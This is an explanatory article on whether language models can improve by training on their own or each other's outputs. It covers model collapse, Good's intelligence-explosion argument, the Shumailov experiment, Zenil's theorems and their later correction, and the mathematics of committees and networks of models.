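# Whether language models can improve themselves by training on their own and one another's outputs

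## Self-training, model collapse and recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements. One proposed route is self-training, in which developers train a language model, or its successor, on text that the model generated. The known hazard is model collapse, in which models lose rare cases, diversity or accuracy over generations of training on model outputs. Researchers disagree about how far collapse limits self-improvement. Some think it is a limit that follows from the mathematics of learning, while others think it results from particular ways of handling data.

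### Language models as probability distributions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, each given the tokens before it, yields a probability for the whole text. The probabilities of all the outputs a model could produce make up its model distribution, usually written *Q*. To generate text, a program draws from *Q* one token at a time.

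Real text has a distribution too, *P*. Nobody can write *P* down, but a corpus is a sample from it. Training adjusts the model so as to lower its cross-entropy, the average of −log *Q*(*x*) over texts *x* from *P*. The penalty is small when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually occurred and large when it gave a low one. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) \;=\; H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

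The term *H*(*P*) is the entropy of real text. It measures how unpredictable that text is to any model, and training cannot change it. The other term, the KL divergence, measures how poorly *Q* approximates *P*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

Suppose that the Walden Pond sentence continues with "blue" half the time and with "green" and "clear" a quarter of the time each. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1.5 bits. A model that gives "clear" a probability of one half and the other two words a quarter each has a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits. Its KL divergence is therefore 0.25 bits, which is the most that better training could remove. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, so lower is better. This model's perplexity is about 3.4, and a perfect model's would be about 2.8. A perplexity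 of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

If a model gives zero probability to a word that real text contains, its cross-entropy on real text is infinite. The omission doesn't raise its cross-entropy on text from another model that has lost the same word, so a test on generated text can miss the damage entirely. Zenil (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that if the training text comes from the model's own distribution, an exact copy of the model has the lowest possible cross-entropy.

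### Good's feedback argument

The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

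Good called the explosion unquestionable, but others have disputed it ever since. Even if a machine can design a better machine, it is unclear how much better the next one will be. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as the central unknown and calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment. The paper compares the process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron releases more than one new neutron on average and dies out if each releases fewer. If a machine that did an amount of work *w* on its own design gained only log(*w*) in ability, reinvesting the gain would yield log(*w* + log(*w*)), and the sequence would soon level off. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who states the condition for an explosion as a "proportionality thesis" that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems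 that the improved system can design.

Good's argument is about design and doesn't require a machine to learn from text it wrote, but writers on the subject often conflate recursive self-improvement with self-training. A company might have a model write a million short stories and train the next model on them without changing its training method. That is self-training, but not recursive improvement in Good's sense. Or a model might discover a better training algorithm, which engineers then use to train its successor on human text alone. In that case the system has improved the process by which it is improved, without any self-training. Evidence that self-training degrades a model therefore counts against recursive self-improvement only to the extent that the improvement depends on self-generated data.

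Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and separated bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. Good's intelligence explosion is open-ended, so success at bounded self-refinement is at best indirect evidence for it.

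### The experiment that made model collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought worry about self-training to a wide public with a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They studied what would happen to later models once text from earlier ones filled the web. The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its language model, Meta's OPT-125m, had 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was tiny even then.

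The team first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on Wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on these predictions, which together made a dataset as large as the original. They continued this process through nine generations, ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds, and tested each generation on real Wikitext2 text.

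Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on this text from 115 to 34. Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points when no original data was kept after the start. Performance fell only slightly when each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data. The comparison is not quite clean, because these models trained for ten passes over the data and those without original data trained for five.

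The figures show that the models got worse, but not that they would keep getting worse indefinitely. An increase of 20 to 28 points took perplexity from 34 to about 54 to 62, still well below the 115 measured before fine-tuning, so the later generations kept a good part of what fine-tuning had taught. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Position* that, in the curves from the paper's 2023 preprint, perplexity first rose, then fell back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

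The sample outputs look worse than the averages. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with garbled but relevant sentences on Perpendicular Revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The team suspected that repetition was causing the decline and penalised repeated phrases, but this roughly doubled the perplexity.

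Part of the drift may come from how the team generated text. They used beam search, keeping the five most probable continuations at each step, so the artificial data favored common phrasing from the start. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) later found that error grew faster in their own language-model experiments when they sampled more conservatively, which is consistent with this explanation.

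### Why rare cases go first

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the original distribution, where the improbable events are. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has far less variety.

A simple calculation shows why rare words disappear first. In *M* samples from a distribution, a word with probability 1/*M* appears once on average, but the chance that it never appears is (1 − 1/*M*)^*M*, or about 37% when *M* is large. If the next model reproduces the sample's frequencies exactly, the missing word now has probability zero, and no later generation that trains only on its predecessor's output can bring it back. Common words can disappear in the same way, but they usually take much longer. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in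 Recursive Training*, proved that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original corpus. A word that occurred 50 times should last about ten times as long as one that occurred five times. Eventually only one word remains, and the chance that it is any given word equals that word's initial probability.

The evidence that rare cases disappear first comes mainly from the mathematics of an idealised process, and the language experiment supports it less directly. When the team used the first model to score text from later generations, it assigned high probability to a growing share of that text, as the theory would suggest. But the later generations also produced a growing number of passages that the first model would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these passages show invented data appearing, which is one of eight things that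 papers have called model collapse, and that the experiment does not show real rare cases disappearing.

Shumailov and colleagues describe three sources of error. The main one, and the only one in the calculation above, is finite sampling, and this error vanishes as the number of samples goes to infinity. The second is limited model capacity. For example, a single bell curve cannot match data with two humps, however much data there is. On its own, this error does damage only in the first generation, because each later model can copy its equally limited predecessor. The third is imperfect optimisation, since training procedures have biases and may miss the best model even with unlimited data and capacity. In practice the three errors compound, and extra capacity can help or hurt, because a more flexible model may correct the noise in a sample or reproduce it faithfully.

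### Closed loops, outside signals and what happens to old data

Whether such errors build up depends on what else enters the training. In a closed loop, the examples and the judgements all come from the models being trained. For example, a model might write arithmetic problems, answer them, mark its own answers and train on those it marked correct. If it consistently calculates 7 × 8 as 54, it will mark 54 correct and train on it.

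If a model writes all the problems and answers but a calculator marks them, the calculator's verdict is an outside signal, meaning information or correction that the model's current distribution does not determine. Real data and laboratory measurements are outside signals too. A calculator used this way is a verifier, the general term for whatever accepts or rejects a model's output, whether a program, a proof checker, an experiment, a person or another model. Zenil gives the example of chess, where a program can generate practically all of its own games while the rules and the definition of checkmate stay fixed outside it. Conversely, a large body of human text may correct very little if it only repeats what the model already represents. The share of generated text in a training set is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop is closed.

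The phrase "closed loop" causes confusion because some authors use it to mean that no people are involved. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when a system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) likewise require only that the loop run automatically, and state that "self" does not rule out separate verifiers or teacher models. A theorem-proving system that trains automatically on proofs a checker has accepted is closed in their sense, but it is open in the sense that matters for model collapse, because the checker can reject a proof however confident the model is.

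Trainers also have to decide what to do with earlier data. Suppose a collection starts with 1,000 human stories and a model writes 1,000 new ones in every round. Under replacement, the trainer discards the earlier data each time, so no human story remains after one round. Under accumulation, the trainer adds the new stories to everything kept so far. After nine rounds the collection holds 10,000 stories, of which 1,000 are human. The human share has fallen to a tenth and will keep falling toward zero, but each new model still trains on all the original stories. Accumulation is therefore an open process even if no new human text arrives. Gerstgrasser and colleagues confirmed that language models deteriorate under replacement and found that they did not under accumulation.

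### Three positions

In the January 2026 version of the paper, Zenil argued that a system trained increasingly on its own outputs must degenerate, that ensembles of models and multimodal systems must do so too, and that recursive self-improvement by this route is therefore self-defeating. Zenil later narrowed this conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the most alarming predictions come from implausible set-ups, above all deleting all earlier data after each round, and that developers can avoid those outcomes through ordinary data retention and curation. Chen and colleagues argue that the evaluator limits self-improvement, since progress has been greatest where a formal verifier checks the outputs and smallest where a model evaluates its own outputs without any other check.

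## The case that training on one's own outputs is self-defeating

Shumailov and colleagues found that one small model got worse over nine generations. In the January paper, Zenil tried to prove more generally that any system trained by standard deep-learning methods must degenerate once it supplies nearly all of its own training data. By September 2026 the paper had two more authors and a new title, *Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026). The revision drops part of the argument and keeps a narrower claim. Much of it concerns whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. That question has little bearing on collapse, but the pages on self-training change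 what the January theorems mean.

### The training mix

Zenil treats self-training as a series of rounds. In each round the trainer takes a share α of the training data from the real distribution *P* and the rest from the current model *Q*:

$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

The subscript *t* is the round number, since both the model and the share can change between rounds. The next model is the one with the lowest KL divergence from this mix.

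In the earlier Walden Pond sentence, "clear" comes next a quarter of the time in real text and half the time in the model's. If α is 0.2, "clear" makes up 45% of the mix (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 50%), and a model that fits the mix perfectly cuts its error from 25 percentage points to 20. Another round with the same share of real text cuts the error to 16 points, and the next to 12.8. Even a modest share of real text keeps moving the model back toward *P*, provided that every round includes it.

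Zenil assumes that an autonomous system must eventually "rely predominantly on its own outputs", and expresses this as the condition that α, the share of real data, goes to zero. This means that the share eventually falls below any threshold, however low, and stays there. That condition is stronger than the quoted words suggest. A system that always took nine tenths of its data from itself would rely predominantly on its own outputs, but its α would stay at 0.1 and the theorems would not apply to it. It is also not obvious that a system that runs without people must run without measurements or other contact with the world.

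If α goes to zero, the mix becomes almost identical to the model's own distribution, *Q*. The mix differs from *Q* by α(*P* − *Q*), so the probabilities of any event under the two distributions differ by at most α. Zenil then derives two kinds of decay, a loss of diversity and a drift away from the truth.

### Loss of diversity

Theorem 2 states that the model's entropy decays. Suppose that α is so small that the trainer in effect fits each new model to *N* samples from the last one. The frequencies in any particular sample differ slightly from the last model's distribution, *Q*, but they average out to *Q* across all possible samples. Entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average. The samples' average entropy is therefore lower than *Q*'s, unless *Q* already gives all its probability to one outcome. Each new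 model reproduces its sample and so inherits the lower entropy.

A coin flip is an extreme example of the effect. A model that gives heads and tails equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If the trainer fits the next model to only two samples, half the time they will match and the next model will have an entropy of zero. The other half of the time, there will be one of each, and the next model will keep the full bit. Expected entropy therefore falls to half a bit in one round, although the expected probability of heads is still one half.

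In the revision, Zenil and colleagues replace entropy with a measure that is easier to follow from round to round, the Gini–Simpson diversity:

$$V(q) = 1-\sum_i q_i^2$$

This is the probability that two independent draws from the model give different outcomes. With four equally likely outcomes it is 0.75. An outcome with probability *q* has a frequency in the sample whose mean is *q* and whose variance is *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*. Since the expected square of a random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance,

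$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q'_i)^2\big] = q_i^2 + \frac{q_i(1-q_i)}{N}$$

Adding this up over all the outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(q')\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)V(q)$$

The same result follows without algebra. Drawing twice from the new model is the same as picking twice from the *N* samples. With probability 1/*N*, both picks are the same sample and cannot differ. Otherwise, they are two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability *V*.

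With 100 samples a round, expected diversity falls by 1% a round, whatever the distribution. For four equally likely outcomes, it starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.68 after 10 rounds, about 0.27 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. These figures are averages over many runs, and diversity sometimes rises within a single run. An outcome with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of disappearing in a given round, as in the earlier calculation for rare words.

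In the January paper Zenil also wrote that a self-referential loop amplifies errors. The calculation doesn't support this, because each outcome's expected probability in the next round equals its present probability. Suppose that a model answers 54 to 7 × 8 in 30% of cases and 56 in the rest. Repeated resampling will eventually leave it with only one answer, which will be 54 in 30% of runs and 56 in 70%, so on average the error doesn't grow. With selective sampling, a trainer who kept only the most probable answer would remove this error in one round, but would make an error with a 60% share universal just as fast.

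The speed of decay depends on *N*, the number of samples per round. Diversity halves in about 0.69 × *N* rounds, which is 69 rounds at 100 samples and about 690,000 rounds at a million. No developer will train hundreds of thousands of generations. Zenil and colleagues prove that diversity goes to zero if the sum of 1/*N* over all rounds is infinite, as it is for any fixed *N*. If *N* grows quickly enough, diversity need never run out. Starting from 100 samples and doubling the number each round would lose about 2% of the initial diversity over infinitely many rounds.

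Even so, a huge corpus doesn't make *N* large everywhere. How much a model can learn about the word that follows a rare phrase depends on how often the phrase occurs. If it occurs ten times in a billion words, the relevant *N* is nearer to ten than to a billion, so the decay could be fast in rare contexts while the averages hardly change. The calculation ignores a neural network's ability to learn from similar phrases, which slows this decay.

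### Drift away from the truth

Theorem 4 concerns a numerical feature of the outputs, such as the proportion of heads or the average length of a sentence. If μ is its mean under the model, the mean in the mix is a weighted average of μ and the real mean, and training adds a random error ξ:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t + \alpha_t\,\mu_P + \xi_t$$

Real data pulls the model's mean back toward its true value. Zenil argues that as α goes to zero, this pull disappears and the equation becomes a random walk, in which each new mean is the old one plus an error. The errors have no preferred direction, but they accumulate. If they all have the same variance, the variance of the mean after *t* rounds is *t* times the variance of a single error. The model's mean therefore wanders from the real one until it reaches the limits of the possible values.

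With a fair coin and 100 tosses a round, the typical error in one round is 5 percentage points. After 25 rounds it is nearly 24 points, slightly less than the roughly 25 points of a pure random walk, because the sampling error shrinks as the coin becomes more lopsided. If a tenth of the tosses always came from a real fair coin, the typical error would level off at about 11 points. Drift and loss of diversity are the same process here, because the frequencies wander until one outcome's frequency reaches zero.

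In January, Zenil drew sweeping conclusions from these theorems. He argued that the Singularity, the runaway growth in machine ability that Good's argument leads to, requires a divergent process, whereas self-training settles on a limited fixed point and brings an "implosion" of diversity. He concluded that real data was "a permanent necessity". Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus a constant, and most other loss functions in deep learning are special cases or closely related, so Zenil held that the proofs covered practically all of current deep learning. He extended them to committees of models and to systems whose verifier is a learned model or a crude proxy. He also offered a philosophical interpretation, that language models make only what Kant called analytic judgements, which spell out what a concept already contains.

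### Perfect imitation changes nothing

The revision's account of self-training starts from the fact that no successor can predict a model's text better than an exact copy of the model. Training with unlimited samples, enough capacity and perfect optimisation would therefore produce an exact copy in every generation, with no loss of diversity and no drift in the mean.

Any decline therefore has to come from one or more of the errors that Shumailov and colleagues described, above all finite sampling. With unlimited data, KL training preserves diversity exactly. In January Zenil had put much of the blame on the loss function, arguing that KL training contracts distributions because it has no mechanism to preserve diversity. Contrary to Zenil's conclusion, the wide use of KL divergence in deep learning means that nearly all such systems would stay the same if they learned to imitate their own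 outputs perfectly. Whether a real system declines depends on the size of its errors.

There is also no fixed amount of entropy that a model must lose in every round, as Zenil and colleagues now acknowledge. A model with 0.01 bits of entropy cannot lose 0.02 bits. With four equally likely outcomes, a model loses about 0.02 bits per round on average if it trains on 100 samples, but only about two millionths of a bit if it trains on a million. A network that smooths over gaps in its data can even gain entropy, by giving some probability to outcomes missing from the data. Later generations of Shumailov and colleagues' model wrote about jackrabbits with coloured tails, so their output had not simply become less varied.

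### How little real data is enough

The most important correction concerns α itself. Leave sampling noise aside for a moment and subtract *P* from both sides of the training mix:

$$Q_{t+1}-P = (1-\alpha_t)(Q_t-P)$$

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. After *T* rounds the fraction of the initial error that survives is the product

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\alpha_t)$$

If α reaches 1 in any round, this product becomes zero and the error disappears at once. Otherwise, the product approaches zero exactly when the sum of the α's is infinite. That can happen even if the α's themselves approach zero, provided they shrink slowly enough. For example, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, whereas 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never passes 0.65.

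Those two sums correspond to two schedules for reducing the share of real data. Under α = 1/(*t* + 2), the share is a half in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The surviving fraction is the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which simplifies to 1/(*T* + 1). Under α = 1/(*t* + 2)², the share starts at a quarter and falls faster, and the product is (*T* + 2)/(2*T* + 2), which approaches one half as *T* grows.

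| Rounds completed | α = 1/(*t* + 2): real share in the last round | Error left | α = 1/(*t* + 2)²: real share in the last round | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 50.05% |

Real data falls to zero under both schedules. The model still reaches the truth under the slower one, but half of the initial error remains permanently under the faster one. So a trainer cannot predict which will happen from α going to zero alone.

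In the January paper, Zenil treated small corrections as negligible. The mix does come arbitrarily close to the model's own distribution, but small corrections can add up to a large one over enough rounds if they don't shrink too quickly. A later section of the paper, on causal correction, contains the inequality that leads to this result. It states that a training round multiplies the divergence from *P* by at most 1 − α, apart from estimation error. Multiplying that bound over all the rounds gives the product above.

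Sampling noise makes the condition stricter. Let *x* be the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones. With *N* samples in a round,

$$x_{t+1} \le (1-\alpha_t)^2\,x_t + \frac{1}{N_t}$$

The first term is the old error after correction, and the second is a limit on the new noise. Zenil and colleagues prove that *x* goes to zero if the α's add up to infinity and *N* × α, the expected number of real examples in the round, grows without limit. Their counterexample to the January claim uses α = 1/(*t* + 2) with (*t* + 2)² samples. In the 99th round, about 100 of the 10,000 samples are real. Over all 99 rounds, about 5,000 of some 338,000 samples are real, or 1.5%. By then the bound on the squared error has fallen to about 0.01.

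Changing only the number of samples shows how much depends on the second condition. Keep α = 1/(*t* + 2) and take four outcomes that are equally likely in reality, so that the true diversity is 0.75:

- With (*t* + 2)² samples, the number of real examples grows by one each round, and expected diversity approaches the full 0.75.
- With *t* + 2 samples, there is one real example a round on average, and expected diversity settles at 0.5.
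- With 100 samples in every round, real examples become rarer and rarer. By the 999th round only about one round in ten has any, and expected diversity goes to zero.

The January paper described the last case, in which the number of samples per round is fixed and α goes to zero. Diversity then does disappear eventually, however slowly α falls. Drift also continues. With equal noise in every round, the slower schedule reduces the growth in variance to a third of a random walk's but doesn't stop it. The January theorems lacked the assumption that the sample size is fixed, or at least that the noise doesn't shrink fast enough to prevent these outcomes.

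The counterexample therefore refutes a claim about the percentage of real data. It requires more fresh real examples in every round than in the one before, so it doesn't show that a system can stop using real data. A company whose stock of human text had stopped growing could not follow that schedule for long. It could reuse the text it had, but that would pull the model toward that text, which is only a sample of *P*.

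### How the press told it

Most readers met the argument before the correction, in a form even stronger than the January paper's. In April 2026, Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* called self-training "a fool's errand" and reported that a model degenerates "whenever said external input is reduced". Zenil's theorems concerned a share of external data that goes to zero. Cutting that share from 50% to 10% and holding it there would slow the data's correction of the model and let in more noise, but it would not cause the decay the theorems describe. Hackaday also wrote that models need a constant supply of human-generated data, but the mathematics requires only samples from the real distribution, whether or not humans produced them.

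One reader replied in the comments that nobody trains a model entirely on its own output, and that developers who damage a model can delete it and restore the old version from backup. The second point is a good objection to the word "inevitable", since a stored model doesn't decay. But restoring a backup only returns developers to where they started, and they need a test that can reveal the damage to know when to restore it. As the examples of the coin and the lost words show, a test that the degraded model writes for itself may miss the damage.

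Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* used the episode as an example of headlines that drop a theorem's conditions. It quoted a blog post titled *AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!*, whose author called recursive self-improvement in language models "mathematically impossible". By then a version of the paper, still under its original title, described the result as "conditional rather than universal" and exempted systems with a persistent outside signal, such as those with fixed axioms or invariant verifiers.

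Web Directions correctly noted that the blog post had dropped these conditions, but it also concluded that the mathematics was fine. The September revision shows that the main condition was itself wrong. Even in the idealised system Zenil modelled, a vanishing share of real data doesn't guarantee collapse unless something also limits how fast the samples grow. Readers would have missed this error if they had checked only whether real systems met the theorem's assumptions.

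### What is left of the argument

Zenil and colleagues now state their thesis as "Closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator," meaning that it isn't a procedure that reliably makes a system better. This follows from the results above. Self-imitation changes a system only when the imitation is imperfect, and sampling errors have no tendency to make the system more accurate, so running more rounds or generating more text doesn't help. Good's argument depends on each improvement making further improvements easier, but pure self-imitation doesn't produce a first improvement.

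This conclusion is weaker than collapse, because it allows for each model to be as good as the last. It is also harder to avoid, because a larger model and more samples would reduce the errors that cause decay but would only bring the successor closer to its predecessor.

In the revision, Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a small experiment on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A program received the first eight digits of a sequence, chose a rule that fitted them, and added more digits to its evidence over 14 cycles. In the closed condition, the chosen rule supplied each new digit. At the end, the program had found the right rule in one case out of 48, and it predicted the next 64 digits with 53.8% accuracy, about the same as at the start and little better than guessing. Accuracy reached 99.0% when the true sequence supplied one randomly chosen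 digit per cycle instead, and 100% when the program could request the digit that its leading candidate rules left most uncertain.

All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement could not distinguish the version that was learning from the one that wasn't. But the flat result in the closed condition was nearly guaranteed, because a digit predicted by the chosen rule can never count against that rule. The other two versions also received true digits that the closed one did not receive, so part of their advantage came from having more data. And the program searched through explicit rules, which is not how a language model learns. The experiment clearly illustrates the thesis, but it is weak evidence about language models.

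The thesis also has a definite boundary, which is the word "matching". Trainers seldom feed a model's outputs back unchanged. If they keep some outputs and discard others, or count some more heavily, they change the distribution that the next model learns. Zenil and colleagues describe this with a weight *w*(*x*) for each example, and for a model's own outputs the new target is

$$Q_w(x) = \frac{w(x)\,Q(x)}{Z_w}$$

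where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a model answers a set of questions correctly 60% of the time, and that a filter keeps every correct answer and a third of the wrong ones. About 82% of the answers that remain are correct, and a successor that matches them perfectly will be right 82% of the time on those questions. It has learned by the same imitation as before, and it has improved. A filter that discarded answers at random would have left it at 60%.

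Zenil and colleagues would credit that gain to whatever chose the weights, and count the filter as part of the learning system. They allow that a neural network, rather than a person, might learn to do the choosing, although they expect open-ended improvement to need explicit models, such as programs or equations, that the system can test. The Kantian distinction is then only an analogy. They say it would count against their view if a system that learned only by matching distributions, with no independent evaluation or equivalent, kept making discoveries in one field after another that held up when others checked them.

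## The case that a committee of models meets the same limit

In a committee, several models train on, vote on or judge one another's outputs. According to Theorem 8 in the February 2026 version of Zenil's paper, this does not remove the limit on self-training, because models that train on their pooled outputs converge on a consensus that differs from the truth. The theorem describes the process as a progressive forgetting. A committee is an obvious remedy to try because a model has nothing to learn from imitating only itself, but other models that began with different data may retain information it has lost.

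In the September revision, Zenil and colleagues omit the theorem and prove nothing about committees. They only warn that a better score may reflect growing agreement rather than growing competence if one family of models supplies the proposals, the training targets and the judgements. Only half of the theorem is correct, because pooling does produce a consensus that is usually wrong but does not by itself make models forget.

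### Pooling as averaging

Suppose that *K* models each contribute the same amount of text to a pool. Drawing a text from the pool amounts to picking a model at random and sampling from it, so the pool's distribution is the average of the models' distributions:

$$\bar Q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} Q_t^{(i)}$$

As with a single model, perfect training on unlimited data reproduces the pool's distribution exactly. After one round, the committee therefore consists of *K* identical models, each equal to the initial average. Their next pool has the same distribution, so further rounds change nothing. That average matches the real distribution *P* only if the members' initial errors cancel exactly.

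The models reach this consensus in a single round and forget nothing afterwards. That round can restore outputs that some of them had lost, because the average gives an output zero probability only if every model does. If one model has lost "clear" from the Walden Pond sentence and another has lost "green", both models can produce both words afterwards. Progressive forgetting occurs only with finite samples, limited capacity or imperfect training, as it does for a single model.

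Real data corrects a committee just as it corrects a single model. If we ignore sampling noise, a committee still reaches the truth when its share of real data follows α = 1/(*t* + 2), the slower of the two earlier schedules.

### What averaging can gain

Two models might assign probabilities to three outcomes that are in fact equally likely. One model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The KL divergence of the true distribution from each model is 0.24 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The average of the two models gives the outcomes 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, which reduces the divergence to only 0.003 nats. One round of averaging has removed about 99% of the error without any new real data.

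The result depends on the second model's errors. The table keeps the first model and changes its partner:

| Second model | Its divergence | Divergence of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (opposite bias) | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (same bias) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 (similar bias) | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (no bias) | 0 | 0.05 |

Two models with the same bias gain nothing. If their biases are similar, their average is slightly worse than the better model, because both underrate the third outcome equally. In the last row, the accurate model gets worse by learning from the inaccurate one.

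A general formula covers all four cases. The gain from pooling, meaning the members' average divergence minus the divergence of their average, is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{\bar Q(x)}{\big(\prod_i Q^{(i)}(x)\big)^{1/K}}$$

The numerator is the ordinary mean of the members' probabilities for an output, and the denominator is their geometric mean. The ordinary mean is never smaller, and the two are equal only when all the members agree. Pooling therefore never does worse than the average member, though it can do worse than the best one, and all of its gain comes from the members' disagreement. After a round of perfect pooling the members no longer disagree, so a second round gains nothing.

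Whether a committee is a closed loop depends on where one draws its boundary. The second model's text is an outside signal to the first model in the example, whose distribution does not determine it, but not to the committee as a whole, which includes both models. Theorem 8 is about the whole committee, and a consensus that no outside signal corrects can stay wrong forever. How wrong it is depends on how much the members' errors overlap. In an exploratory test, Zenil and colleagues found that models from the same family departed from a simple reference class in more similar ways than models from different families did.

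### Finite samples slow the decay but don't stop it

Suppose each of the *K* models writes *N* texts and all of them train on the whole pool. After the first round the models are identical, so their *KN* texts are one sample from a single distribution. Expected diversity therefore falls by a fraction 1/(*KN*) each round, by the earlier rule with *KN* in place of *N*. In the earlier example of four equally likely outcomes, five models that write 100 texts each have an expected diversity of 0.61 after 100 rounds, compared with 0.27 for one model that writes 100. One model that wrote 500 texts would have the same expected diversity as the five, because the committee slows the decay only by supplying more samples.

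The rule also holds if each model draws its own *N* texts from the average instead of sharing them. The models then differ a little, and each is on average 1/*N* less diverse than the distribution it learned from. Their errors partly cancel in the next average, which behaves like a sample of *KN* texts.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, tested almost exactly this case with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One, three or five models generated the training samples, and the total was always 2,000, so only the number of models varied. Without real data, seven rounds of training on one model's output raised perplexity by 87.6 points relative to a control trained on real text. With three or five models, the increase was 85.6 points. The two-point difference was borderline significant over eight repetitions (*p* = 0.047 one-sided, 0.068 two-sided). When half the training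 data was real, the increase was about 2.2 points with either one model or five.

These results fit the calculation, since the total sample was the same in each case. The members were also all copies of GPT-2, so probably few of their errors cancelled out. A committee of models with different designs and training data would be a fairer test of how much averaging can help.

Wang mainly proposes a contagion model of the wider ecosystem, in which language models contaminate collections of text, which then contaminate new language models. As with a disease, contamination persists if the reproduction number, *R*₀, is above 1. *R*₀ is calculated by dividing the product of the two infection rates by the product of the two removal rates and taking the square root of the result. Wang's scenarios give values from 1.1 to 6.6, but the rates behind them are rough estimates. The contagion model also treats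 each collection as either contaminated or clean, so it describes how generated text spreads but not how much harm it does.

### Networks of models that keep some real data

In practice, developers often train one model on another's outputs while also using real data. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, give the examples of Orca, a language model that learned from the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and DALL·E 3, an image generator that learned from captions another model had rewritten. They represent such arrangements as a network. Model *i* has its own real distribution *P*ᵢ, and in each round its successor is the distribution *Q* that maximises

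$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_i}[\log Q(x)] + \lambda_i\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_j}[\log Q(x)]$$

λ is the ratio of generated data to real data. If λ is 1, half of the training data is generated, and if it is 4, four fifths is. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of the generated data that model *i* trains on that comes from model *j*, so the weights for each model *i* add up to 1.

Wei and colleagues first ask whether a small disturbance dies out or grows as the models retrain. The answer depends on an amplification factor β for each model, which limits how strongly the model passes on an error in the data it receives. If the generated data matches the model's real data, the factor is

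$$\beta_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i}\cdot\frac{s_i}{c_i}$$

The first fraction is the share of the training data that is generated. In the second fraction, *s* measures how much a change in another model's parameters alters this model's training signal, and *c* measures how strongly real data constrains this model's own parameters. A mismatch between generated and real data increases β.

Multiplying each weight *w*ᵢⱼ by βᵢ gives a matrix **D**. Its spectral radius, ρ(**D**), is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks with each multiplication by **D**. If ρ(**D**) is below 1, small disturbances die out and the models return to their resting point.

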